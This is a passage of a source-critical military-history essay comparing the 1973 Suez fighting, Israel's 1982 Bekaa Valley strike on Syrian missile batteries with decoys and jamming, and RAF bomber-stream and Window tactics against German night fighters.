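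By evening Adan had about 100 working tanks. Jennings (2024), in *Penetrate, Disintegrate, and Exploit*, counts the other 83 as lost, although the CIA notes that many tanks out of action at this stage may only have needed repair or maintenance. Adan later wrote that "we were prisoners of our own doctrine". The next day Sharon attacked against Elazar's wishes and lost about 50 more tanks. Van Creveld, in *What if the Crossing had Failed?*, says the Israelis launched both days' attacks without adequate preparation, which fits Gawrych's detailed account.

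### Aircraft against the bridges

Without the expected warning, Israeli pilots had to support the ground forces before anyone had dealt with the missiles. The Egyptians anticipated attacks on the bridges and placed heavy air defences within range of them. They also put up dummy bridges and replaced damaged sections of the real ones, often within an hour. Elazar complained that his aircraft had destroyed seven bridges but all were working again the next day.

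Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Bekaa Valley War* (2002) puts Israeli losses in the first three days at 50 aircraft in about 1,220 sorties, or 4 per cent. At that rate, an aircraft has an even chance of surviving 17 sorties. The CIA's figures for the Egyptian front alone are much lower.

| Period | Israeli aircraft lost | Sorties | Loss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 to 9 October | 32 | 1,897 | 1.69% |
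| 10 October to the end of the war | 19 | about 6,500 | 0.29% |
| Whole war | 51 | about 8,400 | 0.61% |

The magazine's count appears to cover both fronts but includes fewer sorties than the CIA found over Egypt alone in four days, so it may leave out patrols by fighters that dropped no bombs. The CIA divided those patrols between the fronts by assumption and called its results illustrative. Even so, the highest daily loss rate it found for Israel over Egypt, 2.86 per cent on 7 October, was lower than the 3.9 per cent on the first day of the 1967 war. The rate fell sharply once the air force gave up attacking the bridges on 10 October.

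The CIA calls the Egyptian defences' record of shooting down aircraft "dismal", but concludes that they did their main job. Israel had no equipment to jam the new SA-6 mobile missile, and its pilots could manage the overall threat only by staying above 10,000 feet, where their bombing was much less accurate. They hardly used napalm or strafing, which require a long, low approach and would have been devastating against the crowded bridgeheads.

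### The reversal of 14 October

The Egyptians had expected to wear down Israeli armour for several more days, but the Israelis stopped charging. To counter the Sagger, one tank in each formation watched for launches and warned the rest, and crews fired at the launch point to distract the operator. According to the CIA, putting infantry back beside the tanks worked best.

Meanwhile Israel had driven the Syrians back and was advancing towards Damascus. Syria appealed for help, and on 12 October Sadat ordered an attack towards the Sinai passes. Lieutenant General Saad el-Shazly, Egypt's chief of staff, and both army commanders objected because the attack would take the troops beyond the cover of their anti-aircraft missiles, but they only managed to delay it by a day.

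On 14 October four Egyptian armoured brigades and one mechanised infantry brigade attacked across open ground with the sun in their eyes. Van Creveld puts the force at 900 to 1,000 tanks, but the brigade strengths Gawrych gives imply little more than 500. The Israelis waited in prepared positions, some with newly delivered American TOW anti-tank missiles. Gawrych counts about 250 Egyptian tanks destroyed, more than Egypt had lost in the whole war until then, while the CIA reports 200.

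Egypt also lost 28 aircraft that day, and one of its division commanders later blamed the Israeli air force for "unacceptable losses" beyond the missile umbrella. Air power was probably only part of the reason for those losses. The CIA found that tank fire accounted for 90 per cent of the Arab tanks destroyed in the war, and on 14 October the Egyptians had advanced beyond the cover of both their anti-tank infantry and their anti-aircraft missiles. Their attack was much like the one Adan's division had made six days earlier.

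On the night of 15 October Sharon's division crossed the canal through a gap between the two Egyptian armies. In the fighting for the approach roads, one brigade lost 56 of its 97 tanks in 12 hours. The Israelis had rebuilt their divisions with more infantry and artillery, but they still had to fly in paratroopers to help clear the Egyptians from the ditches of an experimental farm beside the road.

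Once across the canal, Israeli ground forces attacked the missile sites that their aircraft had struggled to suppress. Each site they destroyed gave the air force more room to operate. A small ground unit would then pin down an Egyptian force and call in an air strike while the main column kept moving. By the final ceasefire, the Israelis had surrounded Egypt's Third Army.

The Egyptian army had rehearsed every step of its own canal crossing, but it reacted slowly to Israel's and had much more trouble dealing with it. Field commanders played down the first Israeli crossing, and Cairo radio was still reporting seven Israeli tanks when nearly a division was across. Shazly wanted to bring four armoured brigades back over the canal, but Sadat refused to withdraw a single soldier.

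After the war Israel bought more self-propelled artillery and better armoured carriers for its infantry. Its air force began developing a way to counter the missile batteries and used it in Lebanon in 1982.

### Planning, surprise and numbers

The CIA based much of its account of the crossing on Shazly's, which it judged consistent with the known facts. Shazly helped plan the operation and had good reason to credit the planning. Gawrych accepts that the planning was good but warns that Egyptian accounts make the deception look tidier than it was, and he attributes much of Egypt's success to Israeli overconfidence. Shazly also had an interest in blaming Sadat for the decision of 14 October, but both army commanders opposed it, which supports his version.

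Egypt's numbers clearly mattered. Israeli intelligence thought Egypt had 400 tanks across the canal when it had nearer 800, and an Israeli battalion of 25 tanks would probably have failed against a reinforced division, even one without Saggers. The CIA found that tanks hit at least 75 per cent of the Israeli tanks destroyed in the war, so the Sagger's reputation is inflated. But that figure covers three weeks and both fronts, so it cannot show what stopped the Israelis on the first afternoon, when the Egyptians had no tanks on the Israeli bank.

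Surprise explains Israel's setbacks on the first day of the war better than those on the third. Because of it, the forward brigades were out of position, aircraft attacked intact missile defences, and the reserves reached the front without their guns. By 8 October, Israeli commanders knew about the missiles, and Elazar had a plan to avoid them. Gonen abandoned it because he expected the Egyptians to collapse as they had in 1967.

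Syria offers a rough comparison. It attacked at the same hour and with the same surprise, and it had a greater advantage in tanks than Egypt did, with more than 1,200 against 177 on the Golan Heights. Its armour pushed ahead with too little infantry, and the Israelis stopped it within a day and defeated it within three. Israel sent most of its aircraft to the Golan first, which helped the Egyptians. But surprise and numbers were not enough for the Syrians when Israeli tanks counterattacked, and the Egyptians had spent years preparing for such counterattacks.

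## Israeli drones and Syrian missile batteries in the Bekaa Valley, 1982

On 9 June 1982 the Israeli air force attacked 19 Syrian missile batteries in and around Lebanon's Bekaa Valley. It knocked out most or all of them and lost no aircraft. Nine years earlier, missiles of the same types had made it very hard for Israeli pilots to support their army at the Suez Canal.

Major General David Ivry commanded the Israeli air force in 1982 and ran the operation from Tel Aviv. In *The Air Arm during the Lebanon War 1982*, he admits that in 1973 the air force had good tactics and some jamming equipment but no proper weapons for destroying missile batteries. In January 1974 it set out its needs in a document. Ivry stresses that this document asked for a "system" rather than a weapon, meaning intelligence, command, communications, training and munitions that worked together.

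### The batteries and the drones

Syria began moving missiles into the valley in April 1981, after Israeli aircraft shot down two Syrian helicopters. According to the CIA's *Military Lessons Learned by Israel and Syria From the War in Lebanon* (1984), Israel had warned Syria not to put missiles there. Syria had few other ways to resist Israeli aircraft. Its fighters had lost a series of air battles over Lebanon, and Ivry says the Israelis had planned many of them.

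According to *The 1982 Israeli War in Lebanon* (Clarke, 1983), a US National War College study, Syria had 40 to 60 SA-6 launchers holding 180 missiles ready to fire. It also had a dozen SA-2 launchers with one missile each and seven SA-3 launchers with about three each. Some 450 to 500 anti-aircraft guns protected the launchers.

In *The Bekaa Valley*, a case study for American staff officers, Clary (1988) blames the Syrians for two mistakes. The SA-6 is a mobile missile, but the crews had dug their batteries in and left them there for over a year. They also neglected emission control, the practice of limiting when and how long a radar transmits. They switched their radars on often and used more of them than they needed when practising engagements.

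Israeli drones recorded all this for months. The Mastiff carried a stabilised television camera and a panoramic camera to photograph the sites. The Scout picked up radar signals, which analysts used to work out the exact frequencies each battery used. The Israelis could then set their jammers and anti-radiation missiles to those frequencies. The Syrian crews got used to the slow drones overhead and mostly ignored them.

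But some of the batteries had moved recently. The Israelis first planned to attack 14 sites, but on 8 June, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, their drones spotted five more SA-6 batteries on the way from the Golan Heights. So at most 14 of the 19 batteries could have been in place for a year. Ivry had asked for a 24-hour delay because he knew that Syria was about to change its deployment, and he was later glad he had. The Israelis found the additional batteries by keeping at least two drones in the air at all times, and Ivry would not attack unless he knew where every battery was that morning.

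He also concluded from the move that Syria probably did not expect, or want, a general war, since it had weakened the defences on the road to Damascus to strengthen those in Lebanon. This conclusion made it easier to recommend the attack to the Israeli cabinet.

### Nine exercises on the border

Clary describes a slower deception, in which Israel rehearsed the invasion through a series of exercises near its northern border over 13 months. Syrian and Palestinian forces feared an invasion and reacted to the first five exercises, but made no real response to the next three. The ninth was the invasion, which began on 6 June. Egypt had likewise hidden its preparations in 1973 inside manoeuvres that Israel had grown used to.

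Clarke gives the same account and says that the Israeli battle plan used the repetition to dull Syria's reactions. Clary also describes the effect as planned. Neither explains what the early reactions were.

The exercises explain the surprise of 6 June better than the success of 9 June. By then Israeli and Syrian troops had been clashing on the ground for two days and Syria had just reinforced the valley, so its missile crews cannot have thought they were watching another exercise. Their commanders seem to have been confident rather than unaware. Clary says that after the SA-6's success in 1973, the Syrians assumed Israel would consider an attack on the missiles too risky.

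### The attack

Ivry had planned to attack at noon, but the cabinet took longer than expected to approve the operation, so he moved the start to 14:00. Clarke puts the start at 15:00, but Ivry remembers that the clocks at every level of command were set for 14:00.

The Syrians responded at once by ordering their own fighters to land. By Ivry's account, the sky was empty of Syrian aircraft within five minutes, so the missile crews could fire at anything that flew without first identifying it. This was a reasonable way to defend against bombers, but it removed the best reason a crew might have had to hesitate over an odd-looking target.

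The Syrian crews had ignored Mastiff and Scout drones for a year, so the Israelis opened the attack with more alarming decoys. They sent a large force of air-launched Samsons and ground-launched Delilahs, which had roughly the speed and radar appearance of attacking aircraft. The decoys came from the south and west with the afternoon sun behind them. The Syrians could sometimes track targets through optical sights, but with the sun in the way they had to rely on radar. As Clarke explains, this made decoys harder to tell from aircraft and kept the radars transmitting for longer.

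The crews fired most of their available missiles at the decoys. By Clarke's figures, they had about 213 ready to launch. At the usual two missiles per target, 106 decoys would have emptied every launcher in the valley, though neither Clarke nor Clary says how many the Israelis used. Specialists aboard a converted Boeing 707 listened to the radars. The Israelis started the second phase once these specialists confirmed that the radars were fully active and that the batteries had begun to reload.

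The Israelis now jammed the radars from the 707, helicopters, the ground and the attacking aircraft. Jamming earlier would have hidden the decoys from the crews they were meant to provoke. Rockets scattered chaff, thin strips that reflect radar waves and fill the screen with false echoes. Ivry says the air force used twice as much chaff and jamming as its analysts had calculated it needed. Artillery shelled the sites, using a Mastiff drone's television picture to correct its aim. A squadron of F-4s then came in fast and low behind the hills and fired anti-radiation missiles. Jamming does not stop a radar from transmitting, so the missiles still had signals to follow.

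About 60 to 80 aircraft bombed what was left. Some Syrian crews kept launching missiles without radar guidance, but these had little chance of hitting a manoeuvring aircraft. Others lit smoke to hide their sites, but too late, and the smoke showed the pilots where to aim. Finally the crews turned off their remaining radars, which Clary calls "the ultimate act of futility". Turning the radars off earlier in the day might have saved some from the anti-radiation missiles, but it would not have stopped bombers whose pilots already knew where the batteries were.

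### Fighters without controllers

About 20 minutes into the attack, the Syrian command changed its mind and sent fighters to protect the batteries. They arrived in small formations, three to five minutes apart, along the same route each time, so Ivry could place his fighters wherever suited him. He allowed only one group of four into the battle area at a time, for a minute or two, because he was more worried about his pilots shooting each other than about letting some Syrians escape.

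The Syrian pilots depended on ground-controlled interception, as the North Vietnamese had in 1967, and the Israelis jammed their radio channels. Clary quotes a witness on the ground who watched a group of Syrian fighters fly figures of eight with no apparent idea of what to do next. Clear channels might not have helped much, because the controllers would have had little to tell the pilots. The Israelis had already destroyed the radars in Lebanon, and the radars in Syria could not detect the Syrian fighters, which flew low to look for the Israeli bombers.

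Ivry's fighters shot down 26 Syrian aircraft in 40 minutes without loss. Air & Space Forces Magazine gives the total as 82 by the ceasefire at noon on 11 June, while Clary and Clarke give 85 for the campaign. Claims of air victories are often too high, as after Operation Bolo, but the losing side gave these some support. The 1984 newspaper article *How U.S. plane helped Israel win a war* quotes a senior Syrian source as saying, "We lost over 80 pilots."

 

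### Where the accounts conflict

The main accounts disagree about the number of batteries destroyed, their types and the time it took.

| Account | Batteries | Time taken | Types | Syrian aircraft shot down on 9 June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarke | 16 to 19 disabled | not given | SA-2, SA-3, SA-6 | not given |
| Clary | 17 of 19 destroyed | 10 minutes | SA-6 only | 23 |
| Air & Space Forces Magazine | all 19 destroyed | within two hours | SA-2, SA-3, SA-6 | about 26 |
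| Ivry | 13 destroyed, 6 "paralyzed" | not given | SA-2, SA-3, SA-6 | 26 |

Clary is probably wrong about the types, since Ivry, who commanded the attack, and Clarke's team, who interviewed American and Israeli officials, both describe a mixture. Clary's figure of ten minutes also seems too short for the three phases he describes, which include a reload and several waves of aircraft. It may cover only the strikes that silenced most of the radars. Ivry called off the attack after about two hours, but he says the Syrian command was in trouble within 20 minutes.

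The number of batteries destroyed depends on what "destroyed" means. Ivry required two separate confirmations for each battery, because smoke or an awkward camera angle could mislead. When he stopped the attack, 13 batteries had two confirmations and the other six had one. His staff also reported that no radars were transmitting anywhere in the valley, and he took this to mean that the missiles were in effect destroyed. But some crews had switched their radars off to save them, and an intact battery with its radar off would not have been transmitting either. A few of the six may have survived at least in part, which would explain why other accounts give a total of only 16 or 17.

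Clary worked only from published material. For the figure of 17, and for most of what he says about the decoys, he cites RAND's *Moscow's Lessons from the 1982 Lebanon Air War*, a study of how a Soviet air force journal interpreted the battle. He also credits the E-2C, an American-built radar aircraft, with a large part in the battle, saying that it guided both the bombers and the fighters. Ivry says that Israel publicised the E-2C's success as a cover story for other activities. The aircraft was designed for use over the sea and, according to Ivry, had many difficulties over land. Israel later tried hard to sell it. So some of what careful outsiders wrote in the 1980s was what Israel wanted them to believe.

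The CIA's memorandum might have settled some of this, since several American intelligence agencies contributed to it, but the CIA released it in 2021 with nearly all of the section on air operations blacked out.

### How much the decoys mattered

Clarke and Clary describe the Syrians firing at the decoys, and Air & Space Forces Magazine also reports that drones went in first to make the crews turn on their radars. Ivry's chapter discusses jamming, chaff, training and command at length but does not mention the decoys. He may have been protecting a method, since he says Israel did its best to conceal its means, or he may have thought other things were more important.

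Intelligence is the strongest rival explanation for the Israeli success. The Israelis knew where all 19 batteries were, and they could bomb a known position without a radar signal. A smaller fight two weeks later supports this explanation. Syria moved new batteries into Lebanon, and a missile shot down an Israeli F-4 in an ambush. Drones followed the batteries as they hid in villages, and Israeli aircraft attacked when the batteries came out. Ivry believes they hit three out of four. He describes this as hunting and credits constant tracking, without mentioning decoys. The Israelis could evidently destroy batteries without decoys, but this time the Syrians had moved and waited, and Israel had lost an aircraft.

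Israeli aircrews had also practised for months against dummy sites in the Negev desert, and the team that controlled the attack had run it many times in simulation. Without that practice, the Israelis could hardly have fitted jamming, artillery and several waves of aircraft into the time the batteries took to reload.

Better aircraft explain much less of Israel's success against the missile batteries than of its success in the air battle. F-4s made most of the attacks on the batteries, and they had failed against the same types of missile in 1973. In the air battle, the Israeli F-15s and F-16s clearly outclassed the Syrian MiG-21s and MiG-23s. Even there, the new AIM-9L missile, which could hit a target from any direction, mattered less than its reputation suggests. Clarke reports that the Israelis found they were firing many of their shots from behind the target, where older missiles also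 worked, so they gave their senior pilots the older, cheaper ones.

Communications may have mattered most in the air battle, though the Syrians' own choices contributed to their defeat. *On Target* (Stephens, 2018) treats the whole battle as the first example of networked air war, in which a force wins by getting information immediately to the people who need it. *The Wars of Eighty-Two*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, instead emphasises training and leadership. The effects of communications, training and leadership are hard to separate because the Israelis were stronger in all three.

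The decoys probably helped mainly by reducing Israeli losses. The Syrian crews were so careless with their radars that they would most likely have switched them on for real aircraft too, giving the anti-radiation missiles targets either way. But the crews would then have fired those 200 or so missiles at pilots. The decoys also let the Israelis time their attack for when the launchers were empty. Their effect was large, but it did not decide the battle. Luck also played a part. Ivry told the magazine that losing no aircraft was "mainly luck", given how many were flying in such a small space.

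### What Syria, Israel and the United States learned

The CIA found in 1984 that the Syrians blamed their defeat on Soviet weapons rather than on how they had used them. This was a convenient explanation, and the Soviet Union accepted it and sent new radars, an automated command system, at least two squadrons of improved MiG-23s, and long-range SA-5 missiles with Soviet crews. The CIA thought Moscow was mainly repairing its relationship with Syria. The agency saw few signs that the Syrians had adopted new tactics to correct the faults of 1982.

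Major General Amos Lapidot, the head of the Israeli air force, made a similar judgement in NZPA-Reuter's *Syrian rockets 'easy targets'* (June 1985). He said that Syria had replaced all its lost aircraft and added missiles, but that the missiles were still easy to attack. Lapidot had an obvious interest in saying so, whether or not it was true.

According to Ivry, Syria's defence minister concluded that the next war would be fought with surface-to-surface missiles, and Syria began buying Scuds. These let Syria avoid the Israeli air force instead of trying to beat it. Syrian missile crews only later adopted cautious tactics like those the Serbs used in 1999.

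On the evening of the attack, Ivry briefed the air force's former commanders. One criticised him for using the new methods in a limited operation, because Israel's enemies could now prepare countermeasures before a bigger war. Ivry had shared this worry, but he came to believe that the deterrent effect justified revealing the methods, since Israel fought no major conventional war between 1982 and 2010, although peace with Egypt could also explain much of that.

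American officers studied the battle closely, and US forces later used decoys of their own. But Clary cautions that Israel had more aircraft in the battle, held the initiative throughout and knew where the missiles were. The CIA warned, "Major lessons are not normally drawn from minor wars", and added that some Israeli tactics would not suit open warfare on the Golan Heights.

In December 1983 the US Navy tried to bomb Syrian air defences in Lebanon. Iddon (2025), in *In 1983, A U.S. Navy Strike Package Got Bloodied And Humiliated*, describes this first American air strike on the Syrians there as a disaster. The comparison with Israel's 1982 attack is loose because the forces and plans were different, but the raid counts against the idea that Syrian crews were so poor that any modern air force could have done what Israel did.

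### Reconstructed engagements as evidence

Operation Bolo, the F-117 shootdown, the Suez crossing and the Bekaa attack are all known in enough detail to trace how each step led to the next. In the Bekaa, Israeli decoys came first, Syrian batteries fired at them, and F-4s arrived while the batteries were reloading. A table of losses for June 1982 would not show this order, which is needed to distinguish a successful lure from a heavy bombardment.

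These cases cannot show how often such deceptions succeed. If the Syrian crews had kept their radars off on 9 June, the Israelis would have lost some decoys and probably tried something else, and few people would have written about it. Historians remember the American flight of 5 January 1967, when no MiGs responded, only because the same trick worked the next day.

Most of the accounts also come from the winners, who have secrets to keep and reputations to protect, and who can misremember even when they are honest. Ivry told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the cabinet finished its discussion shortly after 10:00, but in his chapter the decision comes after 11:00. One account places his conversation with a Czech general about the Soviet reaction in 1991, and the other places it in June 1992. These discrepancies are minor, but they are a reason to be careful with the exact times and numbers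 that only he gives.

Evidence from the losing side, such as the MiG pilot's radio complaint in 1967, is therefore valuable even though there is little of it. The Syrian who admitted to losing 80 pilots had no reason to flatter Israel. The F-117 shootdown has the most contradictory testimony of the four cases, because both crews and both air forces have described it. It also shows the role of chance most clearly, with examples such as the repaired radar and the missing escort. The Bekaa attack may look so tidy partly because the Syrian missile crews have published so little about it.

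## RAF bomber streams against German night-fighter boxes, 1942 to 1944

RAF Bomber Command, the British force that bombed Germany by night, counted its losses after every raid and employed scientists to explain them, so its records cover the nights when a tactic failed as well as the nights when it worked. In 1942 it began sending bombers in a dense formation to overload a German defence that could deal with only a few at a time. The formation beat that defence, but by early 1944 German fighters were exploiting its density.

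### One box of the Kammhuber Line

General Josef Kammhuber, who commanded the German night fighters, divided the approaches to Germany into a belt of boxes, often called the Kammhuber Line. Each box was about 20 miles wide, according to RAF officer O'Dell's essay *To What Extent Did Royal Air Force Employment of Electronic Warfare Contribute*. A Freya radar gave warning at up to 75 miles but could not measure height. Two Würzburg radars, which were more precise but had a shorter range, then took over. One tracked a bomber, and the other tracked a German fighter that circled a beacon until the controller needed it.

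The Government of Canada's *The Offensive at Risk*, from the official history of the Canadian air force, describes the rest of the procedure. Plotters projected the two positions onto a screen as coloured dots. The controller radioed courses and heights to the pilot until the fighter was about a mile behind the bomber and slightly below it. From there the fighter's own radar, which had a range of two miles, brought the pilot close enough to see his target. If he reached the edge of the box first, he had to let the bomber go and return to his beacon.

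One pair of Würzburgs could follow only one bomber and one fighter, so a box normally handled one interception at a time. A common estimate is six interceptions an hour, which allows ten minutes to choose a bomber, bring the fighter up behind it, and attack. A bomber flying at 200 miles an hour crossed 20 miles in six minutes, so the controller had to begin early and seldom had time for a second attempt.

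Kammhuber had designed the system for the raids of 1941, when British crews found their own way to the target and a raid could last more than seven hours. He wanted to meet heavier raids with more boxes, and in May 1942 he asked for 600 more Würzburg radars and 150,000 more ground staff. His superiors, preoccupied with the Soviet Union, refused.

The British studied the German night-fighter system before exploiting it. In February 1942 commandos captured most of a Würzburg radar at Bruneval in France. Aircraft photographed the radar sites, and listening stations recorded how the Germans reacted to probes. By May, Bomber Command knew that a controller handled one interception at a time and that fighters rarely flew beyond the range of their radars. Its staff used this information to deduce the boundaries of the boxes.

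### The arithmetic of saturation

If a force crosses b boxes and takes T hours to pass each one, and each box can make r interceptions an hour, the defenders have at most b × r × T chances to intercept. At six interceptions an hour, one box has nine chances in 90 minutes, however many bombers fly through it. The table compares four ways of sending 1,000 bombers. The eight boxes and 90 minutes match the first bomber-stream raid, and the seven hours match older raids. The 24 boxes are an invented figure for a force on many routes.

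| How the 1,000 bombers fly | Boxes | Hours | Chances per box | Total chances | Chances per 100 bombers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many routes, seven hours | 24 | 7 | 42 | 1,008 | 101 |
| One route, seven hours | 8 | 7 | 42 | 336 | 34 |
| Many routes, 90 minutes | 24 | 1.5 | 9 | 216 | 22 |
| One route, 90 minutes | 8 | 1.5 | 9 | 72 | 7 |

Shortening the raid cuts the chances by nearly four-fifths, and narrowing the route cuts them by two-thirds. The calculation assumes that every box always has a fighter ready, that bombers arrive evenly, and that each box meets the force only once. It leaves out anti-aircraft guns and any fighter hunting outside the boxes. The number of chances is an upper limit. Bomber Command was losing about 3.7 per cent of its aircraft in early 1942, so the real boxes achieved far less than the 1,008 chances in the top row would allow.

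Concentration also requires a large force. A force of 100 bombers crossing the same eight boxes in 90 minutes would still face up to 72 interceptions. Arthur Harris, the head of Bomber Command, therefore had a tactical reason to assemble a very large force, although he chose the figure of 1,000 for publicity.

The Air Ministry's *The Origins and Development of Operational Research in the Royal Air Force* (1963) records that Bomber Command's scientists had argued for concentrating the bombers since late 1941. They advised that at least 50 bombers an hour should reach the target on dark nights and at least 80 when the moon was high. Even these figures made the staff nervous, and the new plan called for nearly 700 an hour.

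The obvious danger of a denser stream was collision. The number of collisions rises with the square of the density, so doubling the bombers per hour quadruples the collisions and doubles the risk to each crew. Nobody had recorded a collision on earlier raids, so the scientists could calculate only an upper limit for the denser stream. They told Harris to expect no more than one collision an hour over the target, and about five cases an hour of a bomb hitting an aircraft below. Harris accepted the risk because he expected fighters and guns to destroy far more aircraft than collisions would.

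### Cologne, 30/31 May 1942

Harris had to use training crews to assemble enough bombers. He thought he might lose 60 aircraft, and Churchill told him he would accept the loss of 100. On the night, 1,047 bombers set out for Cologne in a compact stream. About 870 bombed the city, killing about 500 people and destroying 3,300 buildings. The RAF lost 41 aircraft, or 3.9 per cent.

The stream was no more than 20 miles wide and passed through only eight boxes. Over the whole raid, their controllers managed 25 interceptions, about a third of the theoretical maximum of 72, while hundreds of pilots and radar operators elsewhere had nothing to do. The controllers may have reached their limit at the busiest moments, or found it hard to follow one bomber among so many.

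O'Dell says the attack lasted 150 minutes, which would raise the maximum to 120 chances. But under the operation order, crews were to turn for home after 90 minutes whether or not they had bombed, and Cartwright, in *The Thousand-bomber Raid on Cologne in 1942*, also gives the length as 90 minutes.

Losses in the Cologne raid fell from 4.8 per cent in the first wave to 4.1 in the second and 1.9 in the last, which was also the most concentrated. This suggests that the stream saturated the German defences, probably both the fighter boxes on the way and the guns and searchlights over the city, but the wave figures cannot separate the two effects. The Government of Canada history attributes most of the losses to anti-aircraft fire, which had weakened by the time the last wave arrived. Cartwright blames fighters for about half of the losses, which would still be only about 20 aircraft.

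Collisions destroyed few aircraft in the raid. The Air Ministry found that only one was lost this way, while Cartwright says two pairs collided over the target. Even four aircraft would be less than 0.4 per cent of the force. Bright moonlight helped the crews avoid each other, which made the raid an easy test of the collision forecast, but later figures support the forecast too, as collisions never caused losses on more than 0.25 per cent of sorties between April 1944 and January 1945.

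Bomber Command could not send 1,000 aircraft regularly and soon went back to raids of two or three hundred. A raid of 300 bombers would give eight boxes at most 24 chances to intercept per 100 aircraft, up from 7 with 1,000 bombers. The Germans also expanded the system, mainly within the original western belt, and fitted more of their fighters with radar. From December 1941 to June 1943 they increased the number of serviceable night fighters from 132 to 371. British losses rose to an average of 4.5 per cent in the last five months of 1942.

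### Window over Hamburg

On the night of 24/25 July 1943, RAF bombers heading for Hamburg dropped 92 million strips of metal foil, an early form of chaff that the British called Window. According to *Operation Gomorrah* in Air & Space Forces Magazine, they had held it back for more than a year. A strip returns a strong echo if its length is half the radar's wavelength. The German Würzburg radar worked at 53.5 cm and the night fighters' Lichtenstein radar at 61 cm, so strips about 27 cm long could confuse both.

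By O'Dell's account, the strips of Window from 746 bombers produced echoes like those of 11,000 aircraft, or about 15 for every real one. A box could work only if a Würzburg operator could pick out one bomber and track it, and the false echoes made this impossible. Window also disrupted the aim of radar-guided searchlights and guns. Extra boxes would have helped little, because they would all have had the same problem.

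The RAF lost 1.5 per cent of its force on the first night it used Window. It had lost 7.2 per cent in a raid on Hamburg in similar weather a year earlier, but that is a poor baseline because Bomber Command's aircraft and navigation equipment had since improved. Only 88 of its 802 available bombers had four engines in January 1942, compared with 978 of 1,153 in July 1943. June 1943 is a closer comparison, and losses on the first night with Window were still clearly lower than in that month, when the command's main bomber groups lost between 3.8 and 7.1 per cent of their night sorties, according to figures from the Government of Canada.

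British listeners heard German controllers become agitated as their screens filled, which was further evidence that Window was causing the fall in losses. On three more raids on Hamburg over the next ten days, losses rose to 2.2, 3.6 and 4.1 per cent as the Germans began to recover.

### Fighters inside the stream

Window hid the individual bombers but showed roughly where the stream was. The Germans therefore stopped trying to guide each fighter to one aircraft. Controllers broadcast a running commentary on the stream's position and course, and crews searched for targets themselves. In the Wild Boar method, fighters waited over the target city and attacked bombers they could see against the fires and searchlights. In Tame Boar, twin-engined fighters joined the stream on its way and stayed with it.

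The Government of Canada's *Into the Electronic Age, Hamburg and After* quotes a radar operator whose crew had always fought inside a box until they tried Wild Boar over Berlin in August 1943. They saw about twenty bombers in a short time and shot down two without using radar. "We could have shot down a whole squadron," he recalled. The crew still disliked the method because they were used to working alone.

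The boxes no longer limited how many bombers the Germans could intercept. In March 1944 the Germans had 376 night-fighter crews. If one in five found a bomber, they would make about 75 interceptions, slightly more than eight boxes could manage in 90 minutes. A crew that stayed in the stream could also attack several aircraft. Flying close together had protected most bombers from the boxes, but now it helped a fighter that had found one bomber to find the next.

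New equipment helped German night fighters find the bombers. The SN-2 radar, which most of the fighters carried by early 1944, used a frequency that the existing Window did not affect. Other devices detected the bombers' own transmissions. Many bombers had H2S, a radar that showed the ground below, and Monica, which warned of aircraft behind. Crews commonly left H2S on for the whole flight, much as the Syrian batteries in the Bekaa later overused their radars. German fighters used the Naxos receiver to home on H2S and the Flensburg receiver to home on Monica. Ground stations also tracked H2S, and General Schmid, Kammhuber's successor, called it "the most reliable basis for plotting the enemy's courses".

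Average losses over Germany rose from 4.1 per cent in November 1943 to 6.3 per cent in January 1944. O'Dell cites wartime RAF studies that treated a loss rate of 5 per cent over three months as too high for an effective force. Some officers wanted to stop concentrating the bombers, but the scientists objected that scattered bombers would again be easy targets for fighters under ground control. They proposed replacing the one long stream with several small, compact ones, so that the Germans would have to decide which to attack.

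The scientists had worried for some time about what the Air Ministry study calls "stereotyped attacks". They recommended more diversions, separate routes, and an end to route-marking flares, because the flares probably helped the Germans more than the bombers. Headquarters saw the merit of these changes but wanted to be sure that the old tactics had failed, and Harris ordered a change only after several bad nights. According to the study, the scientists' maps were partly to blame. For a long time the maps showed the bombers' routes and where fighters had attacked, but not how the German units had moved to get there.

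### Nuremberg, 30/31 March 1944

Bomber Command usually rested its main force when the moon was bright, but it planned the attack on Nuremberg because an early forecast predicted high cloud that would hide the bombers on the way out. The crew of a reconnaissance aircraft then reported that this cloud was unlikely, but the command did not cancel the raid. It sent 795 bombers and, according to the Air Ministry, did not follow the new tactics that night.

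The Germans ignored a minelaying diversion near Heligoland. The Bomber Command Museum Archives' *Significant Operations* recounts that their fighters met the bomber stream just before the Belgian border and fought it in moonlight for the next hour. The RAF lost 82 bombers on the way out and near the target. The attacks slackened on the return flight because most of the fighters had to land. In all, 95 bombers were missing, or 11.9 per cent of the force, which was Bomber Command's heaviest loss of the war.

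The raid shows how badly a single stream could suffer once fighters were inside it. It is weaker evidence about the effect of predictability, because the bombers also left bright condensation trails in a clear sky and might have suffered badly even with a less familiar plan. Four nights earlier, a raid on Essen with successful diversions had lost only 1.3 per cent of its aircraft. But Essen is much closer to England, so the difference cannot all be due to the diversions.

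### Reading the loss rates

Chance makes small differences in loss rates between raids hard to interpret. If each of the 1,047 crews sent to Cologne had run the same independent risk, the loss of 41 would be consistent with a true loss rate of about 2.7 to 5.1 per cent. The real uncertainty is wider, because one change in the wind or one well-placed fighter unit can affect many crews at once. But chance cannot plausibly explain the fall in losses at Hamburg or the heavy losses at Nuremberg.

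Whether the stream appears to have worked at Cologne also depends on the comparison. The loss rate was slightly higher than on previous raids against the city but lower than the average for clear, moonlit nights. The second comparison is fairer because moonlight helped fighters find bombers, but the average covers many different targets. The Air Ministry reports that the scientists soon "proved conclusively" that concentration reduced losses. Its account relies largely on the scientists' own histories of their work, and the Cologne figures alone would not justify such confidence.

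Weather could also affect losses regardless of tactics. During the winter campaign of 1943–44, the RAF kept its losses below 5 per cent on nine raids, but severe weather had grounded many German fighters on four of them. On 24/25 March 1944, strong winds scattered both the bomber stream and its Window. The RAF lost 72 bombers and attributed 50 of the losses to radar-guided guns, although fighters were usually the greater danger.

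Losses could differ widely between crews flying in the same months, and the causes were hard to separate. In June 1943 No. 6 Group, the Canadian group, lost 7.1 per cent of its sorties, while No. 5 Group lost 3.8 per cent. The scientists first suspected poor tactics. After two more studies they mainly blamed inexperience, since No. 6 Group had sent many of its seasoned crews to North Africa. It also flew more vulnerable aircraft, and because its bases were in the north, it joined the stream close to the enemy coast on raids to the Ruhr.

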